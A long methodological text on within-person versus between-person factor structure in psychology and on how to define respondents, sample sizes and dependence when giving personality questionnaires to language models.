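Borkenau and Ostendorf (1998), in *The Big-5 as States*, had 22 students rate themselves on 30 Big Five items every day for 90 days. They correlated the items across days for each student and also averaged the 22 correlation tables. They then factor-analyzed the individual and averaged tables, and rotated each solution to match the known structure of differences between people as closely as possible.

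The factors from the averaged table matched the Big Five substantially, while those of individual students matched less well. Borkenau and Ostendorf concluded that the Big Five are useful for describing how a person's states vary over time, and recommended keeping the five-factor model separate from the idea that the factors are traits.

Rotation toward a target inflates every match, because it picks the most similar of infinitely many equivalent solutions. With 90 days of data, a correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.11 in one student's table and about 0.02 in the average of 22 tables. Because of this extra noise, individuals would match less well than the average even if they all had the same five factors. But averaging also hides real differences, as it did for the typists, whose correlations of +0.80 and −0.80 averaged to zero.

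Later work on three of the 22 students helps to separate noise from real differences, at least for the six extraversion and six agreeableness items. In every pairwise comparison, the best model gave both students the same loadings but different intercepts. The items therefore seem to have measured the same two dimensions in each student, but students at the same level of a trait answered some items differently. When intercepts differ, differences between people can follow a different pattern from variation within a person. The evidence is limited because the analysts selected students whose ratings showed no obvious trends and assumed two factors for everyone. For one student, it was doubtful that the agreeableness items shared a single dimension.

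Larger samples confirm the result for the average within-person structure. *Psychometric Evaluation of a Big Five Personality State Scale* reports that five factors fitted well both between and within persons in three samples totaling 1,041 people, using daily questionnaires of 20 and 10 items. A multilevel model of this kind normally estimates one within-person structure for everybody, which corresponds to Borkenau and Ostendorf's averaged table. The model can fit well even if many individuals depart from that structure.

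### Mental abilities over 100 sessions

Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues (2020), in *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures*, examined whether a person's performance on mental tests varies from day to day in the same pattern as it varies between people, where the general factor of intelligence, g, is prominent. They used data from the COGITO study, in which 101 adults aged 20 to 31 did nine tasks in about 100 sessions over roughly six months. Three tasks measured perceptual speed, three measured episodic memory, such as recall of word lists, and three measured working memory, which holds and updates information for a short time. The researchers took the between-person structure from a pretest and a posttest on the same tasks.

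Each participant's sessions gave a nine-by-nine correlation matrix. Schmiedek and colleagues measured the distance between two matrices by the symmetrical Kullback–Leibler divergence, the information lost when one matrix describes data that follow the other. For K normally distributed variables it is

divergence = trace(Σ₁Σ₂⁻¹) + trace(Σ₂Σ₁⁻¹) − 2K

where the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Identical matrices have a divergence of 0.

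The average divergence between a participant's matrix and the matching between-person matrix was 5.90. Chance alone would have produced about 0.85 if every participant had the between-person structure. For comparison, the average between-person matrix diverges by 0.80 from a matrix in which the three abilities are unrelated, and by 11.36 from one in which they are a single ability. For all 101 participants, the divergence was larger than chance would explain. The 95% confidence interval was 1.93 to 4.03 for the closest participant and 12.24 to 24.21 for the most distant.

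Participants' matrices also differed from each other, by 6.84 on average. Part of this difference came from practice, which raised some scores steadily over the months. When Schmiedek and colleagues removed these slow trends, the participants' matrices differed from each other by only 3.01, but still differed from the between-person structure by 5.67. Day-to-day fluctuations therefore seem to have a structure that people partly share and that differs from the structure of differences between people.

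The general factor was much weaker within persons. Schmiedek and colleagues measured its strength by adding up the weights in the combination of the nine tasks that captures the most variance, scaled so that the squared weights add up to 1. The sum is 3 if all tasks contribute equally, with a weight of 1/3 each, and smaller if the weights are unequal or some are negative. The sum was 2.93 between persons, 2.08 within persons, and 1.06 within persons after removing the trends.

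Working memory was central at both levels. In a model with a general factor above the three abilities, working memory's loading on that factor was 1.00 in every analysis. Perceptual speed's loading was 0.27 between persons and 0.55 within persons, but the within-person loading fell to −0.06 once the trends were removed. Practice evidently improved speed and memory together over the months, but people's memory was not better on the days when they were faster.

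A likely reason for the weaker general factor within people is that many of its causes stay constant in an adult over six months, so they don't contribute to within-person correlations. Schmiedek and colleagues mention genes, birth weight, nutrition and schooling, which can make one person better than another at most tasks. Motivation varies from day to day, but it need not affect every task. The study did not test this explanation. Measurement error probably also weakens the within-person correlations, because an adult's performance varies less from day to day than it differs from other people's, so error makes up a larger share of the within-person variance.

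Schmiedek and colleagues also tried to predict a person's score on one task from their scores on the other eight tasks that day. With de-trended scores, predictions from the between-person correlations were no better than the person's own average for almost all tasks. Each person's own correlations gave the best predictions, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because those correlations were calculated from the same days they were used to predict.

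### Sorting dimensions by level

A single distance shows that two structures differ but not where. Von Oertzen, Schmiedek and Voelkle (2020), in *Ergodic Subspace Analysis*, developed a method that divides the dimensions of a set of variables into those found mainly between persons, those found mainly within persons, and those about equally strong at both levels. It needs one between-person and one within-person covariance matrix, and has four steps:

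1. Average the two matrices.
2. Rescale and rotate the variables so that the averaged matrix has variance 1 in every direction and no correlations.
3. Find the principal components of the between-person matrix in these new coordinates. For each component, the between-person share of the variance and the within-person share add up to 1.
4. Subtract the within-person share from the between-person share. Von Oertzen and colleagues suggest treating a component as ergodic if the result lies between −0.1 and 0.1.

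Each component's ergodicity value is (B − W)/(B + W), where B and W are its variances between and within persons, and it ranges from −1 to +1. In their hypothetical example, typing speed and accuracy correlate at 0.5 between typists and −0.5 within each typist, and all variances equal 1. The sum of speed and accuracy represents skill. Its variance is 3 between typists and 1 within them, so its ergodicity value is (3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 0.5. The difference represents the trade-off between speed and accuracy, and its ergodicity value is −0.5.

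In the COGITO data without trends, the method found two dimensions that were mainly between persons, three that were roughly ergodic and four that were mainly within persons. The strongest between-person dimension was g, with a value of 0.314. Overall, the data resembled a simulation in which the within-person structure was an equal mixture of the between-person structure and an unrelated one. The method gives a separate result for each dimension, whereas the Ergodicity Information Index reduces a whole data set to one number.

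The strongest within-person dimension, with a value of −0.542, contrasts the numerical speed task with the verbal and figural ones. A negative value requires only that the difference between two tasks varies more from day to day than from person to person, and random error in each day's scores can cause that without any trade-off between the tasks. Von Oertzen and colleagues do interpret it as a trade-off, in which someone who does well on the numerical task on a given day does worse on the verbal task. The factor loadings that Schmiedek and colleagues report for the same tasks do not fit this interpretation. After the trends were removed, the three speed tasks had loadings of 0.44 to 0.63 on a shared factor, so on average they correlated positively within persons, at roughly 0.2 to 0.4.

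The values also depend on the total variance at each level. If the within-person matrix were exactly half the between-person matrix, the loadings would have the same pattern, yet every dimension would have a value of 1/3 and the method would not classify any of them as ergodic. Equal values across all dimensions indicate a shared structure whatever their size, so an analyst should look at the whole row of values as well as the cutoff.

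### What to expect, and how many occasions it takes

The within-person and between-person structures of a new questionnaire will probably overlap in part. The overlap is likely to be closer for the average person than for any one individual, and closer for some traits than for others. Existing studies give little basis for predicting which traits will overlap. Positive and negative mood had similar average correlations at both levels in four comparisons but not in a fifth, which used ratings of low-arousal moods. Only repeated measurements with the new questionnaire can show how much its two structures overlap.

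The number of occasions needed depends on whose structure the researcher wants to estimate. For a single person, the standard error of a correlation of 0.3 is about 0.13 with 50 occasions, 0.09 with 100 and 0.05 with 400. Fisher and colleagues required at least 44 observations per person in their largest sample, but only to estimate single correlations. Strohacker and colleagues' exercise study had about 50 per person for 12 items, Borkenau and Ostendorf had 90 for 30 items, and COGITO had about 100 for nine tasks. Fifty is therefore a bare minimum for factor-analysing one person's answers to a dozen items, and 100 or more is safer.

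These figures assume that the occasions are independent. A person's mood at noon resembles their mood at ten, so closely spaced ratings contain less information than the same number of independent ones. If half of any deviation from the person's average carries over to the next rating in both variables, 100 ratings estimate a correlation about as precisely as 60 independent ones.

The number of people matters more than the number of occasions for estimating the average within-person structure. In simulations by von Oertzen and colleagues, the standard error of an ergodicity value was 0.2 with 25 people and 25 occasions and 0.06 with 250 of each. Most of the gain came from adding people, and going beyond 25 occasions helped little. However, all the simulated people had the same within-person structure, so the result does not show that 25 occasions are enough to find out whether real people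 share one structure.

Measuring each trait at least twice on the same occasion allows a researcher to estimate measurement error and separate it from real change, which adding more occasions does not do. The COGITO participants did two to eight blocks of each task per session, so researchers could show that scores varied more between days than between blocks on the same day. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (Harry, Ngong and colleagues, 2026) lacked this check. The study used three posts from each of 1,667 Reddit users and had the language model GPT-4o fill in personality and other questionnaires as if it were the author of each post. About 73% of the variance in the scores was within persons, which Harry and colleagues attribute mostly to context. But they scored each trait by two methods whose results correlated at only 0.06 on average, so much of that 73% may be error. They reply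 that the share was almost the same for all 26 traits and both methods, but error of similar size in every score would also produce that.

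## Deciding what counts as a respondent

A psychologist who questions 22 students for 90 days knows which rows come from the same student, but a researcher sampling a language model has to decide which outputs count as coming from the same respondent. Until the researcher decides, the covariance can't be split into between-respondent and within-respondent parts, as in the section on ergodicity.

In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) ask whether GPT-4 is "a single individual with some variation of answers to the same prompt" or whether its probability distribution is a population, with each answer coming from one member. They use both views, treating models as individuals to measure how readily the models agree with any statement, and as populations to look for factors. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive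 Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, call this a measurement unit problem. Because a model learns from text by countless people, its output could represent all of them or one "average" person. Peereboom and colleagues assume a population in their own study.

Other researchers count each persona as a person. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, a 2025 critique, describes the usual prompt, which contains a description of somebody, the material to react to, and the questionnaire. Still others give the questions to many models and count each model as a person, as Kriegmair and Wulff do in *Machine individuality* (2026). *Position* (2025), which argues that AI needs tests of its own, finds no consensus on what to count as a person. It accepts that different studies may need different units but objects to ad hoc choices, because a questionnaire's parameters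 have to be estimated from a sample of some defined population.

The table lists the four candidates. It assumes that every repetition starts without memory of the others.

| Candidate | Persons | Occasions | Stationarity | Homogeneity | Claim the rows could support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is one individual | One | Repeated calls or sessions | Holds while weights, prompt and settings stay fixed | Nobody to compare with | How this model's answers to this prompt vary |
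| The model is a population | Calls or sessions | None, since each member answers once | Unknown | Unknown | How the model's spread of answers compares with that of a human population |
| Each persona is a person | Personas | Repeated runs of each persona | Holds under the same conditions | Fails, since personas differ on purpose | How the model's answers differ between described characters |
| Each model is a person | Models | Repeated runs of each model | Holds between updates | Fails, since models differ | How the models in the study differ |

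### One model as one individual

Test theory defines a person's true score as the average answer over endless independent repetitions of the same question. People remember the question and get tired, so nobody can collect such data. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Functional Thought Experiments*, recount how test theorists instead imagine asking a Mr. Brown whether he favours the United Nations, washing his brain, and asking him again. The proportion of favourable answers over many rounds is his true score.

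Separate calls do this to a model in practice, so the answers are independent draws from one distribution as long as the weights, prompt and settings stay the same. If a provider returns token probabilities, the researcher can calculate the true score from them without repetition. For example, the probabilities invented earlier for "Am relaxed most of the time" at temperature 1 give a true score of 0.01 × 1 + 0.04 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 + 0.60 × 4 + 0.20 × 5 = 3.94.

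Repeated calls to a model with the same prompt meet the conditions for ergodicity more exactly than any human data, but only because nothing about the respondent changes between calls. A person's mood, sleep and company differ from one occasion to the next, and each can shift several answers at once. A model has no such states that vary between calls, so its answers to different items correlate only if it gives them in the same session. Each session counts as one independent occasion.

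Stationarity can break without the researcher noticing, for example when a provider updates a model but keeps its name. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, cites large changes in GPT-4's performance on several tasks between its March and June 2023 versions. A survey, *Humanizing LLMs* (2025), describes a milder case, in which GPT-3.5-Turbo's average Big Five scores showed no statistically significant change over two weeks that spanned an update. But factor analysis uses variances and covariances, which can change even when the averages do not. Researchers can reduce the risk by requesting a dated version of the model and recording when they collected each row.

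Lin also warns about research software that stores a model's reply and returns it when the same request is repeated, which fills the table with copies of one draw. Changing the temperature from row to row, as Peereboom and colleagues did, causes a different problem, because the rows then have different variances and no longer come from one configuration.

Peereboom and colleagues say the choice of unit matters because "no instrument can be validated on a single individual," which is too strong as a general rule. P-technique factor-analyses one person's answers over many occasions, and Nesselroade and Molenaar describe a design that repeats this analysis person by person and looks for patterns that recur. In the exercise study by Strohacker and colleagues, the first factor for two participants consisted of the same six positive items. Each factor came from one person's answers alone, and the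 study compared the two people only afterwards. Their average scores on those items were 26 and 17.

The remark is right about a questionnaire meant to tell people apart, since data from one person cannot show whether it does. But Peereboom and colleagues define validity partly by whether changes in a trait cause changes in the answers, and one person can provide evidence of this if the trait changes. Repeated calls with one fixed prompt provide no such evidence, however many the researcher makes, because the supposed trait never varies.

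When a researcher varies the prompt, it is unclear whether the resulting rows come from one individual in different states or from different individuals. Hagendorff, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Psychology*, advise reading self-report results as a property of a model with a particular system prompt, since personality scores are so sensitive to prompting. On that view, each combination of model and system prompt is a separate individual. This is the safer default for questionnaires. A researcher who wants to claim that a model has a trait across prompts has to sample prompts, because many answers to one prompt are not enough to infer it.

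### One model as a population

Psychologists have had the same dispute about people. Suppose 70% of the people at John's level of intelligence solve a certain problem. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, distinguish two readings: each person may have a 0.70 chance of solving it, or 70% may always solve it and 30% never. A single test cannot show which reading is right. A proper check would require giving each person the problem many times and brainwashing them after each attempt so that they forget it, as in the thought experiment about Mr. Brown.

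Separate calls to a model erase the memory of earlier answers, as the brainwashing thought experiment requires, but no simulated respondent persists from one call to the next. If a model agrees with a statement in 70% of separate calls, one can describe it as an undecided individual or as a population in which 70% agree. Both descriptions predict the same data because each supposed member of the population answers only one question. With separate calls, the population view therefore adds no testable claim about its members.

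Sessions look more promising, since a member could persist for 50 items, but the answers reveal little about whether one does. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model agrees with the first of many similar statements with probability 1/2, and with each later one with probability (agreements so far + 1) / (answers so far + 2). The probability rises to 2/3 after one agreement and to 3/4 after two, but the model is only following its own earlier answers.

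Suppose instead that each session starts by drawing a character whose probability of agreeing, p, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and that this character answers each statement independently. Under the first mechanism, the probability of two agreements in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Under the second, it is the average of p² for p between 0 and 1, which is also 1/3. The two mechanisms give the same probability for every possible series of answers, so no analysis of these answers, including factor analysis, could distinguish a model that copies itself from one that has taken on a character.

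These sessions are not ergodic, although they all start from the same weights and prompt. Across sessions the model agrees half the time, but a single long session settles at its own rate, which may be 10% or 90%, so its average differs from the average over many sessions. The sessions are stationary because, before a session starts, every statement has the same chance of agreement and every pair of statements has the same correlation, 1/3. They are not homogeneous because each session ends up with a different mean.

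Real sessions may not be stationary either. Lin notes that early information drops out as a long conversation fills the model's context, which can change later answers. Shuffling the items partially tests the population view. A character who answers each item independently gives the same joint distribution of answers in any order. If shuffling changes the correlations between items, something other than such a character is affecting the answers, though unchanged correlations would not show that the characters exist.

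There is also some evidence against treating a model as a crowd. Lin (2027), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, discusses a 2023 experiment by Aher and colleagues on the wisdom of crowds, the effect in which the errors of many independent guessers cancel out. The simulated guessers did not reproduce the effect because their errors were not independent. Later models may behave differently, but all calls to one model still share the same weights. Lin concludes that language models are neither individual participants nor populations of independently varying individuals, and that researchers must justify using the statistics of either case.

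The population view remains useful for one purpose, which is comparing a model's distribution of answers to a survey question with that of a human population. *Position* notes that some studies do this. The comparison doesn't require the members of the model's population to have traits of their own.

### Personas and models as people

Unlike repeated calls, personas give the researcher respondents who differ from one another and can be questioned again. *Elder-Sim* (2026), a platform that simulates elderly people for care research, measures how stable its personas are. It gives them the same questionnaires repeatedly and computes an intraclass correlation, rating values of 0.90 and above as excellent. Such a study violates homogeneity by design, because a shy persona and an outgoing one must have different means.

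If each item is asked in a separate call, a persona fits the simplest trait model from the section on ergodicity, so every correlation in the full table comes from differences between personas. Random variation only weakens these correlations. If both items have an intraclass correlation of 0.5, a correlation of 0.80 between the personas' true scores will appear as 0.40 in a table with one run per persona. Asking all the items in one session adds within-persona correlations.

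If each persona counts as a respondent, the resulting factors describe how one model's answers change with the description it receives. All the personas share the model's weights, so its stereotype of accountants affects every accountant in the sample. The researcher also chooses the descriptions, which determines much of the between-person variance. Applying the factors to people requires comparing the model's answers with people's own.

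If each model counts as one person, no invented characters are needed. Kriegmair and Wulff had models rate words repeatedly and split each rating into four parts: a part shared across models for that word, the model's general tendency to rate high or low, its tendency specific to that word, and a remainder that changes between repetitions. Only the remainder is within-person variance in the sense used here.

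Models are hard to treat as separate persons because many are related. *Position* counted about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, many of them built on a few pretrained models, and asks what a representative sample would be. Two models fine-tuned from the same base are more like siblings than strangers. When a model is updated, the researcher can treat the new version as the same individual on a later occasion or as a new individual. Treating it as the same individual is reasonable only for studying change over time, and the occasions are then the versions, not the runs within each version.

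Repeating the questionnaire with the same models does not show whether the results would hold for other models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* reports that the scores of its 25 models correlated at 0.965 or more between runs. It notes that this measures how stable those models' scores are, not whether the factors would appear in a new sample of models.

### Units and pseudoreplication

Lin separates three units that a simple data table runs together:

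- **Unit of observation:** one response to one item in one session.
- **Experimental unit:** the smallest thing that the researcher independently samples or manipulates. In a comparison of several models it is the model, in a study of prompt wording it is the prompt condition, and in a test of repeated runs it is the session.
- **Unit of analysis:** the level at which the researcher draws conclusions. If a study averages 20 runs per model and compares the averages, it is the model, although the study collected 20 observations of each.

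In a reading experiment, one participant who reads 40 sentences gives 40 observations but is still one participant. Similarly, a model that answers 40 prompts in one session gives 40 observations from one session. Counting them as 40 participants is pseudoreplication, which Lazic (2010) defines in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* as treating observations as statistically independent when they are not.

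Pseudoreplication, which counts non-independent observations as independent, is common even in fields with longer experience of experiments. Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) examined experiments that treated parent animals and measured their offspring. The unit in these experiments is the treated parent, however many pups it has. Only 22% of the studies replicated the correct unit, and 46% had pseudoreplication. Sampling many answers from one persona prompt is like measuring many pups from one treated parent.

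Some studies of language models define their units. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a test prompt, its paraphrases and all the resulting outputs as one unit, because these outputs share the prompt's topic and difficulty. Counting rows instead would inflate the effective sample size of one measurement more than a hundredfold. But the paper reports one statistic by unit in one place and by row in another.

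Matching run numbers can also make separate outputs look as if they came from one respondent. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) compares Chinese and English answers by matching them on model, item and run. Matching on model and item makes sense, since the same model answers the same question in both languages. But a model's third run in Chinese is ordinarily no more closely related to its third run in English than to any of its other English runs, so the model is the better unit for the comparison.

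### How much 1,250 rows are worth

Medical researchers have a formula for the information lost when observations come in clusters, such as patients who share a clinic. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in primary care patients* gives it as the design effect, the factor by which a clustered study must increase its sample to match one with independent observations. For n rows in clusters of m rows each, dividing by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

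effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ICC)

Suppose a researcher runs 50 personas 25 times each and gets 1,250 rows. If the intraclass correlation of a score is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 24 × 0.5 = 13, and the rows carry as much information about the average persona as 1,250 / 13 ≈ 96 independent rows. A standard error that ignores the clustering by persona is too small by a factor of √13, or about 3.6. This agrees with the work Lin cites, in which naive standard errors could understate uncertainty threefold or more.

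The next table gives the effective sample size for the same 50 personas with other numbers of runs.

| Runs per persona | Rows | ICC 0.1 | ICC 0.5 | ICC 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 250 | 179 | 83 | 54 |
| 25 | 1,250 | 368 | 96 | 55 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 459 | 99 | 55 |

Adding runs cannot raise the effective sample size above the number of personas divided by the intraclass correlation, here 50 / 0.5 = 100. Using 200 personas once each would give 200 independent rows with less than a sixth of the calls. But estimating the intraclass correlation requires running some personas at least twice.

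The figure of 96 rows also overstates how much data there is for a factor analysis. The formula concerns the precision of an average, which the 25 runs improve by reducing noise in each persona's score. The pattern of differences between personas still comes from only 50 personas. Averaging the runs leaves one row per persona, so a 50-item questionnaire gives a table with 50 rows and 50 columns, and 50 respondents are far too few for a factor analysis of 50 items.

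An effective sample size from one study is a poor guide to another. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* makes this point about design effects in medicine, which depend on cluster size. With language models, the intraclass correlation itself depends on the settings. Lin points out that it reflects the randomness of a model's answers to a given prompt, whereas in a medical trial it reflects real differences between sites.

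The temperature example from the first section shows the effect. Suppose the personas' true scores have a variance of 0.59, and each persona's answers vary around its true score as much as the answers in that example did. At temperature 1 the intraclass correlation is 0.5. If the true scores stayed the same at temperature 2, the correlation would fall to 0.33, and the effective size of the 1,250 rows would rise from 96 to about 140. Yet the standard error of the overall average would rise slightly, from 0.111 to 0.113, because noisier rows make an average of the same number of independent rows less precise. Reporting the standard error and the number of personas helps readers avoid mistaking a larger effective size for greater precision.

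What counts as a respondent also depends on what the researcher wants to generalise to. The 25 models in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* answered in 30 runs each, giving 750 rows. If 0.965 is taken as the intraclass correlation of a single run, the effective sample size is 750 / (1 + 29 × 0.965) ≈ 26, close to the number of models.

If all 1,250 persona rows come from one model, they form a single cluster for any claim about language models in general. If answers from the same model correlate at 0.5 relative to answers from other models, the effective sample size is 1,250 / (1 + 1,249 × 0.5), or about two. Lin recommends treating results from fewer than five models as describing only those models.

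## Repeated samples from one prompt

A researcher who gives one model the same 50 items 400 times gets 400 rows of data from a single configuration. The structure those rows can have depends on which answers come from the same call or session and on whether anything else changes between rows.

### One call per item

Suppose each item goes to the model in a separate call, with the same prompt and settings. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (Zhao, Du and Wang, 2026) models such calls as independent draws from one fixed distribution. The result below for the covariance between any two items is derived from that assumption, not from an experiment.

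Let X_ri be the answer to item i in row r. The model draws it from item i's own distribution, which has mean μ_i and variance σ_i² in every row. The answer to item j comes from a different call, so the two draws are independent, and the average of their product (written E) equals the product of their averages:

Cov(X_ri, X_rj) = E[X_ri X_rj] − μ_i μ_j = μ_i μ_j − μ_i μ_j = 0

The expected covariance matrix of the 50 items therefore has the variances σ_i² on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. The grouping of answers into rows is arbitrary, so the table contains 50 separate answer distributions and no information about how answers to different items are related. Adding rows would only make the estimate of each distribution more precise.

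Correlations computed from a real table will not be exactly zero. With 400 rows, a correlation whose true value is 0 has a standard error of 0.05, so about 56 of the 1,225 pairs among 50 items will exceed 0.10 in size by chance. Software will extract factors from these chance correlations too. One common rule keeps every factor that accounts for more variance than a single item does. With 50 unrelated items and 400 rows, it keeps about 23 factors, and the first accounts for about as much variance as 1.8 items. The rule that compares each factor with its counterpart in random data keeps few or none.

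A model can answer very consistently and still produce rows with no stable differences between them. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models*, Huang, Jiao and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a Big Five questionnaire at temperature 0 under 2,500 combinations of instruction, item wording, language, option labels and option order. Its five scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.4, against 0.7 to 0.9 in people, and they concluded that the questionnaire was reliable for this model. Their result shows that the model's average answers are stable, but psychologists usually call a questionnaire reliable when it separates respondents by more than its own noise. Rows from a single configuration differ only by noise, so reliability in that sense is zero however little the answers vary.

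Covariance appears as soon as some condition differs between rows and affects several answers in the same row. If c stands for that condition and the items still go out in separate calls, then

Cov(X_i, X_j) = covariance, over the values of c, of the expected answers μ_i(c) and μ_j(c)

This is the covariance of personal means from the earlier split, with conditions in place of people. Researchers add this covariance deliberately when they use personas, and a provider can add it by accident. Suppose each answer has a variance of 0.59, as in the earlier temperature example, and a model update halfway through data collection raises the expected answer to every item by 0.5. If the script completes one row at a time, every pair of items then has a covariance of 0.25 × 0.5² = 0.0625 and a correlation of about 0.10. Sending the 20,000 calls in random order avoids this, because the model version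 that answers an item is then unrelated to its row.

### Changing the temperature from row to row

Temperature is another condition that all the answers in a row can share. This example is again a derivation with invented numbers. A model assigns each option a score called a logit, and the difference between two options' logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities at temperature 1. On each of two five-point items, the model favours one end of the scale, the midpoint's logit is 2 lower, and the other options have negligible probability. The favoured end is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as the midpoint at temperature 1, and e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely at temperature 0.5.

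| Temperature | Favoured end | Midpoint | Mean if the model favours 5 | Mean if the model favours 1 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 4.96 | 1.04 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 4.76 | 1.24 | 0.42 |

Half of the 400 rows use each temperature. If 5 is the most likely answer to both items, each item's expected answer is 0.10 above its overall mean at the lower temperature and 0.10 below it at the higher one, so the covariance is about 0.0102. Each item's variance is the average of its variances at the two temperatures, 0.07 and 0.42, plus 0.0102, which gives 0.256. The correlation is therefore 0.0102 / 0.256 = 0.04. If the most likely answer is 5 on one item and 1 on the other, the correlation is −0.04. Drawing the temperature uniformly from 0 to 1 gives correlations of nearly the same size.

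A researcher with 400 rows could not detect a correlation of 0.04 between two items, because the standard error is 0.05. The correlation would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance at about 2,400 rows.

The effect is much easier to detect with fifty items. If all of them behave like these two, every pair has a correlation of 0.04 in absolute value, as a single factor with loadings of 0.2 in absolute value would produce. That factor accounts for 1 + 49 × 0.04 ≈ 3 items' worth of variance, well above the 1.8 that chance produces, so a factor analysis would find it. The sign of each item's loading depends only on which end of the scale the model favours. If the model favours 5 on flattering statements and 1 on unflattering ones, the analysis would yield a general factor of good character, even though only the sampling setting changed. An item for which the model favours the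 midpoint, with symmetric probabilities on either side, has a mean of 3 at every temperature and does not load on the factor.

Temperature also affects any statistic that divides by the spread of answers. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) used models to repeat published experiments. At temperatures of 0.1 and 0.5, it found 12 effect sizes above 4.0, the largest being 21.6, while no effect exceeded 2.0 in the human replication project used for comparison. The paper reports that answer distributions were wider at higher temperatures, with no other shift in its histograms. In the example above, the mean shifts by only 0.2 points, which is enough to create the factor but easy to miss in a histogram.

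### Answers that share a session

*QSTN* (Kreutner, Rupprecht et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways of presenting a questionnaire. The single-item format uses a new call for each question, the sequential format asks the questions one after another in one session, and the battery format puts them all in one prompt and collects the answers in one reply. A model writes a reply token by token, so earlier answers in a battery affect later ones much as they do in the sequential format.

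Researchers have practical reasons to avoid the single-item format. Kreutner and colleagues simulated 7,530 survey respondents with ten models, asking 16 questions about feelings towards social groups. With the largest model, the battery took about an hour and a half, single items took more than three hours, and the sequential format took nine and a half. The battery also brought that model's distribution of answers within population groups about 8% closer to the real one than single items did, and Kreutner and colleagues recommend it as the default for long persona prompts. However, they compared answers question by question and did not test whether the correlations between questions, which factor analysis depends on, resemble those of people.

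Answers within a session can be correlated without any trait causing the correlation. *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality* (Kang, 2026) analyses a case in which the second of two yes/no answers repeats the first with probability r and otherwise comes from the second question's own distribution. The covariance of the two answers is then r times the variance of the first.

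A similar derivation applies to a whole questionnaire. Suppose each answer repeats the previous one with probability 0.5, and all items have the same answer distribution. Neighbouring items then correlate at 0.5, items two places apart at 0.25 and items five places apart at 0.03. If the questionnaire cycles through the five personality dimensions, consecutive extraversion items are five places apart and almost uncorrelated, while neighbouring items from different dimensions correlate strongly, so factor analysis would group the items by position. Shuffling the items separately for every row spreads this dependence over all pairs and produces a weak general factor. With 50 items, each pair correlates at about 0.04.

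Actual models carry answers over in less regular ways. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measured the effect in 22 open-weight models. He wrote six yes/no questions for each of 120 topics, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?". He then inserted either Yes or No as the model's own answer to one question and measured how this changed its answer to another question on the same topic. The two versions of each conversation differed in a single token, so that token must have caused any difference in the model's answer. On average, switching it moved the probability of a Yes by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in the smallest Qwen3 model.

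The direction of the effect varied even more than its size. An earlier Yes raised the chance of a later Yes in all question pairs for one model, but in only 12% of them for another, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. Qwen had been told to answer as an adult taking an opinion survey. When Armstrong told it to act as a helpful assistant instead, the share rose to 81%. Two studies that each gave this model the same questionnaire in a single session could therefore find correlations of opposite sign because their system prompts differed.

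Armstrong also removed one direction from a model's internal activations, using the same direction for all topics, and at most 17% of the carry-over remained. A single source that acts on every topic would probably appear as a general factor in a factor analysis, but Armstrong did not run that analysis. He inserted the first answers instead of having the models generate them, and he asked only yes/no questions, so carry-over may differ on five-point scales.

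Carry-over from earlier answers can make a questionnaire look more reliable. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *CAPE*, gave 120 personality items to seven models, both in separate calls and with all earlier questions and answers in the context. They ran each test three times and counted the items that got the same score every time. When they reworded the answer options between runs, GPT-3.5-Turbo gave identical scores on 12% of the items in separate calls and on 70% with the history. They attribute the increase to earlier answers serving as examples for later ones. The history also shifted the personality scores, most of all in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo.

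Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found that history can also have the opposite effect. Their framework, PERSIST, gives models a 44-item Big Five questionnaire and a 27-item one on dark traits. It presents the items in 250 orders and 100 wordings, mostly at temperature 0, where there is no random draw. Nearly all the variation therefore comes from the researchers' changes to the input. For each item, they computed the standard deviation of the answers across runs.

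| Change | Effect on the spread of answers to an item |
|---|---|
| New order of items | Adds spread only if the model sees its earlier answers |
| New wording of items instead of new order | More spread in the four models above 50 billion parameters, no significant difference in the 19 smaller ones |
| Keeping the conversation history | More spread in the 19 smaller models, less in the four larger ones |

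The first row agrees with the derivation for separate calls, where the order of the other items cannot affect the model's answer because the model cannot see them. When items were reordered, even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale.

The two studies differ partly because Sandhan and colleagues kept the items in the same order in all three runs. A history that begins the same way each time can lead the model to repeat its answers, whereas PERSIST's varied inputs gave small models a different history in each run. Random item order is good practice for estimating averages, but in a session it also means that each row's answers are influenced by a different sequence of earlier items. *Distributional Validity of a Korean Synthetic Persona Panel* (2026) tested this in a 36-item battery. Up to 14% of the personas changed their answer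 to an item between two passes in the same order, compared with up to 32% when each persona got the items in a random order.

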